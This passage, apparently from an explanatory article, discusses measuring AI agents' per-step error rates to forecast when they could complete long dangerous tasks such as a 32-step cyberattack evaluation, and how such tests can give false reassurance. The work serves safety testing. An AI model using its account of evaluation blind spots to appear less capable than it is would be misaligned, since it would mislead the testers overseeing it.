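An error rate of 25% per step is much easier to measure than a success rate of one in a trillion. A test of 300 separate steps would usually measure the error rate to within five percentage points, and repeating the test every few months would show how fast the rate was falling.

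The results on dangerous work also suggest that counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's 32-step attack, but it got halfway on average, and about two months after its release Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes finished it. The simple chain model would probably have overestimated Opus 4.6's chance of finishing, but in a safety test a false alarm is a much smaller problem than a missed danger. The biology trial showed a similar pattern, with signs of a benefit in the intermediate steps but not in the number of people who finished.

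Testing each step separately can still give false reassurance, because an agent may do a step well on its own but badly in the middle of a long project. Recording errors during long runs would catch some of these failures. A few hard steps may account for most of the risk of failure, so testers should also add up the error rates of the individual steps instead of relying on an average. Even with these measures, if models lack a necessary skill, the number of steps they complete could stay flat until a new model has that skill.

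The larger difficulty is knowing which error rate is dangerous. That depends on the number of steps where the work can go wrong, and overestimating that number tenfold would put the expected date about 13 months too late. Testers could reduce this uncertainty by giving agents similar but harmless projects of increasing length and recording the length at which they succeed half the time. But they shouldn't treat that length as the limit of what an agent can do for someone who keeps trying. With a constant hazard rate and 1,000 independent attempts, a group would have a 90% chance of completing a task nearly nine times as long, and a 10% chance of completing one 13 times as long.
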